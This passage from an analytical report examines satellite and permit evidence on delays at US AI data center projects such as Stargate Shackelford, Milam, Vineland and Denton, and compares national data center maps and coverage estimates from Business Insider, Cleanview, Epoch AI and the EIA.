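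SynMax's explanation of the 69 percent is confusing. SynMax calls this group the "coin-flip zone" in its table and says in the text that accuracy at the median date is "near 50%, exactly as probability theory predicts". That would be right only for projects due exactly on the median date. The projects in this group are due earlier, so well over half should be late, and 69 percent is unsurprising.

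The table's rows suggest where the 50 percent came from. The 12 projects in the first row and the 39 in the second should make up the whole group due before the median, but SynMax lists 100. Subtracting the first two rows leaves 49 projects, of which 24 (49 percent) were late. The row headings include the phrase "within 90 days", so these 49 may be projects due shortly after the median date. By capacity, only about a fifth of them were late. SynMax's warning was therefore least reliable for projects due close to its median date, which is hard to see in the 69 percent figure because it combines them with easier cases.

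SynMax doesn't report how often its on-time estimates were right, but its totals allow a rough calculation. Late projects total 5.5 GW, of which 5.2 GW is in the group of 100, so only 0.3 GW of the 3.5 GW in the other 68 projects was late. If SynMax had predicted "late" for the 100 and "on time" for the 68, it would have been right for 8.4 GW out of 11, or 76 percent.

That result depends on how much capacity was on time. SynMax gives 5.5 GW, but if 10 GW came online and 5.3 GW of it was from projects added later, only 4.7 GW came from the original list. With the lower figure, the overall success rate falls to 69 percent. Either way, the satellite estimates did considerably better than always predicting a delay.

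A harder test would compare SynMax's forecasts with a simpler use of the same images. If SynMax used the 413-day interval in September 2025, then under its median rule a building due on June 30, 2026 was on schedule only if its first structure had appeared by mid-May 2025. The analyst's main contribution would then be dating that structure correctly. SynMax also took the actual opening dates from reports that usually give only the quarter. Some may be wrong, as Industrial Information Resources' date for the second building at Abilene probably was.

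The check doesn't directly confirm the Financial Times's 40 percent, because that figure was a share of projects and counted only delays of more than three months, while the 50 percent is a share of capacity. A project due in December 2026 can't be three months late until the end of March 2027.

### Missing chillers in New Jersey and Texas

SynMax's estimates depend mostly on the early stages of construction. SemiAnalysis has shown that chillers, which workers install near the end, can reveal a delay more directly.

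Nebius, another company that rents out AI computing, has a planned 300 MW campus in Vineland, New Jersey. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. It planned to save time with precast and prefabricated parts, and the walls and roof did go up very fast.

In September 2025, a DataOne executive said the first 50 MW building was about to be delivered. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that workers were only then lifting the first batch of chillers, enough for 25 MW, onto the roof. In an image from December 15, they were still installing the second batch. SemiAnalysis estimated that the building reached its full 50 MW in January or February 2026, four or five months after the September target. It noted that finishing the building in 10 or 11 months was still very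 fast for the industry.

SynMax's evidence for the site suggests an even longer delay. Its thermal drone images showed that the cooling units across the first building's roof were all cold, and *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concludes that the building was "not yet energized". The article says construction of the second building started on January 22, 2026, so the drone flight was probably later. SemiAnalysis, however, had counted about 25 MW as energized by mid-December.

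The two findings are hard to reconcile if both firms mean the same building. A few computers under test might not have warmed the roof noticeably in winter, but 25 MW of working computers should have. SemiAnalysis seems to have inferred from the installed chillers that the first half was in use. Installed chillers show only that a building could be fully operating, though their absence is strong evidence that it can't be.

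Core Scientific had promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025 across several data center sites, including Denton, Texas, and had already reported delays from permits, design changes and weather. A satellite image from October 29 showed several Denton buildings without chillers. Because nine weeks remained to install, connect and test them, SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the target and warned its clients before CoreWeave announced its third-quarter earnings.

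SemiAnalysis chose both examples to illustrate its skill, so they don't show how often its warnings are wrong. The reasoning is still easy to check, since anyone with a sharp image from late October could have seen that the Denton chillers were missing.

Other causes of delay don't appear in images of the site, so construction can look on schedule even when a data center will be late. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are building a Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where satellite images showed foundation work in early 2026. In June, Oracle expected to hand over the site in the first half of 2027. But the campus depends on a gas pipeline that had not been approved. New Mexico had refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators had opened a longer review. SemiAnalysis, which found these problems in permit records, therefore expects the first power in 2029.

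### The named sites in late 2026

None of the disputed sites is known to have opened by its original date:

| Site | Original date | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ajman | Third quarter of 2025 | Roof still in progress in November 2025 |
| Vineland, first 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 at the earliest |
| Denton | End of 2025, as part of 250 MW for CoreWeave | Several buildings without chillers on October 29, 2025 |
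| San Marcos, first 50 MW | Third quarter of 2026 | Shell not started by June 2026 |
| Shackelford, first building | Second half of 2026 | State filing gives February 2027 |
| Milam, first building | October 2026 | Under construction at the end of August 2026 |

The table doesn't show that most data centers are late, because SynMax or SemiAnalysis had picked out every site in it except Ajman as late or likely to be late, and SynMax doesn't name the projects behind the 5.5 GW that arrived on time. Abilene had the fastest first phase that Cleanview has measured, but its third and fourth buildings missed their planned date of March 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

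Shackelford is the best test of the companies' denials because its public schedule can be compared with later records. In August 2025, Vantage Data Centers announced that it would deliver the first building in the second half of 2026.

Observers disagreed about how far construction had advanced by April. SynMax reported work on one building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists steel framing on three, in an image from about April 14. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* describes vertical construction on five and foundations for two more, in an image from April 13. Construction may have advanced a little after SynMax's image, but Epoch AI's and Cleanview's images were taken about a day apart, so those two probably used different definitions of when a building starts to rise. SynMax's description made the campus look furthest behind.

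The estimates for the first building were closer together. SynMax gave December 2026 as the earliest date and the end of 2027 if the project kept to a typical pace, according to Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment*. Cleanview compared the site with Abilene and expected the first power between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Epoch AI saw the first steel on January 18, 2026, and adding SynMax's usual 413 days gives early March 2027.

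Vantage's own state filing, registered on June 29, 2026, gives a similar completion date of February 15, 2027 for one of the buildings (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page*, 2026). The filing calls it Building 5, but Epoch AI calls it Building 1, evidently because it will be the first to finish. Such dates can change, but this one is six weeks after the end of the period Vantage had promised. SynMax was therefore probably right that the building would be late, despite Oracle's statement that it was on time.

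Whether the building would count toward SynMax's 40 percent depends on which date SynMax used as the deadline. A building finished on February 15 is less than three months late if "the second half of 2026" means December 31, but more than four months late if SynMax used the middle of that period.

A building can also be delivered before its computers are running. Epoch AI notes that Vantage's date is for handing the building to its tenant. It allows another six months to install and test equipment, so it expects the building to operate from August 2027. The campus will generate all its own electricity from gas engines, none of which were visible in April. On November 19, Texas approved a 2,582 MW plant for the campus, replacing a permit for 709 MW. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) describes construction as well underway in an image from October 18 but doesn't report that any building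 has opened.

The evidence on Milam is less clear. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, registered the day before the Financial Times report, gives October 15, 2026 as the completion date for the first building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* lists steel framing and roofing there on March 23. Epoch AI expects the whole campus to be operating at the end of 2028, based mainly on how long other gigawatt sites have taken, with some extra time for delays.

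When SB Energy applied to sell shares to the public on August 31, it wrote in its filing, "No data center capacity is currently in operation," as quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*. The company listed Milam as under construction and expected its first data center revenue to come from another site, a 50 MW first phase in Austin. This doesn't prove Milam is late, because the first building wasn't due for another six weeks and rent may start after completion. SB Energy's *Digital Infrastructure* page also lists Milam as under construction, but with a capacity of about 750 MW instead of the original 1.2 GW. The plan may have shrunk, or the lower number could include only the IT power.

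The share filing is also a reason to be cautious about SB Energy's denial in April. A company spokesperson had repeatedly suggested that the Austin site would not be a data center, and said in late August that it was still planned as a research and development center. Days later, SB Energy described it to investors as one of its first two data centers (Haaland 2026, *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*, Four Points News).

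## National maps and how much of the build-out they cover

The dispute over delays was partly about incomplete lists of projects, and nobody has a complete list of American data centers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that private directories vary in completeness and accuracy. One of them, Data Center Map, had more than 4,000 American entries in October 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. But that number includes planned sites, and the directory relies partly on voluntary submissions from operators.

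Three investigators have instead compiled lists from permits, company documents and satellite images. Their totals measure different things, so they can't be added together:

| Investigator | What the list covers | Sites | Total | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | US data centers with air permits, built or approved | 1,416 | 224 to 359 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if all are running | End of 2025 |
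| Cleanview | US data centers that plan behind-the-meter power | 59 | About 90 GW of generation planned, 2 GW operating | Mid-2026 |
| Epoch AI | AI data centers, mostly in the US and mostly opened since 2024 | 99 | 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power | Late November 2026 |

### Business Insider's permit map

Business Insider asked every state and Washington, DC, for the air permits that data centers need for their backup generators. The permits gave the location and owner of each site, and the reporters estimated its electricity use from the number and type of generators. They published the first map in 2025 and updated it in June 2026 in *See if there's a data center near you* (2026). Of the 1,416 sites on the updated map, 176 received permits in 2025 and the rest in earlier years.

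A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year, so the estimated total equals an average load of 26 to 41 GW. The range is wide because electricity use depends on the servers, how often they run and how they are cooled. A single number would have hidden this uncertainty, though Amazon called it misleading to publish a range. The developer QTS objected more convincingly that the estimates project future use and that its current use is lower.

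Two companies disclosed how many data centers they have, and the map showed too few for Equinix and too many for Meta. Equinix, which rents out data center space, said it had 79 built or under construction at the end of 2025, but the reporters had found permits for only 56. They listed 38 for Meta, which said it had 28 and that some of the others were offices. The Meta error hardly affects the electricity total, since the disputed sites account for 0.2 percent of the company's estimated use. The missing Equinix sites could affect the total more, though some may share a permit with another building.

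Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) describes larger gaps. Authorities had fully or partly redacted the permits for 17 of Google's 53 data centers and four of Meta's 38 to protect trade secrets. Two Meta sites with their own power plants had no plans for backup generators, so the estimate leaves them out. Colossus and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana appear far smaller than they are because they lack permitted diesel generators.

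Business Insider calls its electricity estimate "certainly an undercount" for this reason. The estimate is probably too low for what the permitted sites would use if developers built them all, but it could still be too high as a forecast, because some of the projects may never open.

### When generators mislead

Nationally, backup generator capacity seems to be a reasonable guide to data centers' electricity use. The Breathe Project, a clean-air group, estimates that American data centers had 55 GW of diesel generators in 2024 and used about 200 TWh of electricity, an average load of 23 GW. Generator capacity was therefore 2.4 times the average load. The group's 2018 figures, 20 GW and 76 TWh, give almost the same ratio, 2.3. The ratio would be less informative if the group had calculated generator capacity from electricity use.

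The method can badly underestimate a single AI campus, such as Stargate Abilene. The site has 62 backup diesel generators and ten gas turbines, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. Virginia has permitted about 10,500 data center generators with a total capacity of 27 GW, an average of about 2.6 MW each. At that size, Abilene's diesels could supply about 160 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the full campus needs about 1,176 MW, so counting only the diesels would give a figure about one seventh as large.

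Adding the turbines can instead overstate the load. They bring the total to about 520 MW, but the turbine application covered only the first two buildings, which need about 294 MW. If the diesels also belong to those two buildings, the permitted capacity is 77 percent larger than the load. The permits also don't show how Crusoe will use the turbines. They allow continuous operation, but the company told Floodlight that it would run the turbines only for backup.

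### Cleanview's survey of private power plants

Cleanview's survey, by its chief executive Michael Thomas, covers the kind of site that is hardest to measure from backup generators. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that data center projects, unlike power plants, have no public queue, and that developers often hide behind holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Thomas went through hundreds of permits, securities filings, utility filings and press releases. Air permits were especially useful because they often list the turbine model. He then checked the status of each project in high-resolution Airbus images.

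He found 59 data centers that planned to generate their own power, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the United States. Developers had announced 92 percent of the generating capacity since the start of 2025, and very little of it existed:

| Status of the power plant | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW | 36% |
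| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW | 2.2% |

The satellite check makes the bottom two rows much more reliable than the top two, which depend on developers' plans. But the definition of "under construction" still changes the result by a factor of seven. Thomas gives 1.1 GW in the table, where the term refers to the power plant, and about 7.8 GW in his forecast for 2027, where it refers to the data center as a whole. At Stargate's Shackelford campus, for example, buildings were going up but the generators had not appeared.

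xAI's turbines account for 1,498 MW of the operating total, or three quarters, based on images from May 13. If 198 MW of that was at Colossus 1, about 1,300 MW was in Southaven. The state's order of July 30 listed 1,776 MW there, and using that figure would raise the operating total by nearly a quarter. The total also counts Abilene's turbines, most of which may have been idle.

Other counts of private power plants are hard to compare with this one. Business Insider found at least 20 permits for plants serving data centers through the end of 2025. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a nonprofit that monitors pollution, counted 74 planned gas plants that would connect directly to data centers, including three expansions. A campus can have more than one plant, as Meta's does in New Albany, so the counts of 74 plants and 59 data centers may be consistent.

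### How Epoch AI estimates its coverage

Epoch AI can't count the data centers it has not found, but it can estimate how many AI chips the world has. A separate Epoch database estimates sales of chips by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Because the companies often don't publish exact numbers, it relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes. Epoch AI converts the chips into H100-equivalents and compares the worldwide total with its total for the listed data centers:

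Coverage = computing capacity at listed sites ÷ computing capacity of all AI chips deployed

On December 3, 2026, the listed sites had an estimated 46 percent of total computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent (Epoch AI). At 46 percent, the missing sites together would have slightly more capacity than the listed ones. They would have more than twice as much if the listed share were 30 percent, and about a quarter as much if it were 79 percent.

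A rough calculation gives coverage of 39 percent, well within the published range. The five largest listed sites have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power. If the other 94 had the same ratio, all 99 would have about 17 million H100-equivalents. The worldwide total passed 15 million in January 2026, and Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports from Epoch AI's June update that it doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the total would reach roughly 44 million by December, and the 99 sites would have 39 percent of it.

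The range is wide, probably because a wrong assumption about which chips Google or Amazon installs changes the figure for every site where it applies. The sales estimates can also be wrong. Epoch AI uses related estimates of chip ownership to decide which chips a site has, so the numerator and denominator are not fully independent.

Coverage was 44 percent with 86 sites on September 16, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Adding 13 sites raised coverage by only two percentage points because worldwide computing capacity was growing too. If worldwide capacity doubled every seven months, it would have grown by nearly 30 percent between the two dates, so the listed capacity had to grow by about a third.

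Tech Jack Solutions reports that an older Epoch database of GPU clusters has more than 500 entries but covers only 10 to 20 percent of worldwide GPU cluster performance. Computing capacity is concentrated in a few very large new sites, so 99 well-chosen entries can cover more of it than 500 that include many small or old clusters. Epoch AI last updated the older list in March 2026, and its coverage will have fallen if nobody has added the newest sites. The two percentages have slightly different denominators, but that doesn't explain the whole gap.

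### Which sites are missing

Epoch AI is most likely to miss data centers below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage. Some are in older buildings or city centers and lack the equipment that makes a large campus recognizable from above. Epoch AI can also miss larger sites if their cooling equipment is not visible outside. It deliberately leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

Foreign sites are harder to find because many governments don't put permits online. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make up for this, but most of the list is still American. The list therefore probably overstates the American share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI may also find a building without learning which AI company rents it or how much of it the company rents, so its totals for OpenAI or Anthropic can be too low even when its worldwide total is right.

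These omissions make the worldwide total too low and the typical data center look too large. They also make it hard to measure growth from the total, which rises when researchers discover an old site as well as when a company opens a new one. The 46 percent is a share of computing capacity. The share of power is probably lower, because the older sites that Epoch AI leaves out tend to have chips that do less work per watt.

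Gaps in coverage affect records less, because a missing site matters only if it is larger than the record holder. Epoch AI calls Colossus 2 the "largest known" AI data center by IT power, at 1,246 MW, and drops "known" when it ranks sites by computing capacity. An unknown American campus of that size is very unlikely, because neighbors and utilities would notice its cooling system and power supply. An unknown record holder in China is harder to rule out, but it would have to be far larger than Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

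### Official figures to check against

No official count of American data centers or their electricity use existed by early December 2026. The usual national figure comes from a model by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates electricity use from equipment shipments, the power each device needs and simulations of cooling. The laboratory estimated that data centers used 5 percent of American electricity in 2024, according to *GETs, demand response can ease near-term data center electricity price pressure* (Howland, 2026). The laboratory's reference case for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent.

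This model allows a rough check of the permit map. Business Insider says its latest range is 50 percent above the previous year's, so the range for sites permitted through 2024 was about 150 to 239 TWh. The Breathe Project's figure for 2024, about 200 TWh, falls within that range and is close to the laboratory's 5 percent. But the permit range includes some sites that had not opened and omits others that had, and these errors may have canceled out.

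A Harvard-led study of 403 very large US data centers lowered its estimates between its early and published versions, though both covered the same number of sites and the same period, May 2024 to April 2025. The early version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), estimated that the sites used at least 2.10 percent of the country's electricity. The version published in November 2026 puts the share at about 1.8 percent, or 82 TWh, according to *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026). The estimate of carbon dioxide emissions fell by half, from more than 52 million tons to 25.7 million.

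The 82 TWh is about 40 percent of the national total for 2024, whereas Business Insider attributes the "vast majority" of its total to sites of 40 MW or more. Part of the difference is that the permit map includes sites not yet built, many of them very large. The study may also have missed some large sites, and there is no official list to check it against.

The EIA's pilot studies, which were voluntary and covered only three regions, could not settle the question either. But Tech Jack Solutions reports that the companies the agency approached operate 1,066 data centers in those regions. That is three quarters of the permit map's national count, which suggests that the map misses many small sites. The EIA's definition of a data center includes a section of a building that mainly houses servers, and such a section may not have its own generator permit.

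In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on April 9, EIA (2026) wrote that the pilot data would not be official statistics. It expected to finish a second group of pilots, in at least three more states, by September 30 and then develop a mandatory survey. By late November, Voltgrid News had found no published pilot results. In November, the agency proposed an annual survey that would begin in 2027 and collect data for the previous year. Its notice doesn't say whether companies would have to respond. This matters because fewer than a third of companies answered a Texas state survey about data centers' water use (Martinez, 2026).

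The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to its survey. That is close to the permit map's 1,416 sites, but it doesn't confirm the map, which includes sites that developers have not yet built. Once the EIA publishes the survey's national totals, researchers could use them to check the permit map's electricity estimate. They could also check Cleanview's operating total if the survey keeps the pilots' questions about behind-the-meter power. They could not use national totals to check Epoch AI's figures for individual campuses.

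Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in late October, would go further. It would require operators to disclose their energy use and the EIA to publish information on existing and proposed data centers, with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*).

According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), Congress took a smaller step on December 1 when it passed an act requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities file every year. Federal regulators have also approved a rule under which utilities must report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, including in PJM, the largest eastern grid. Utilities meter their customers, so these reports would not depend on data center operators' willingness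 to answer. But a utility's meter doesn't record electricity that a data center generates for itself, and Colossus 2 generates nearly all of its own.
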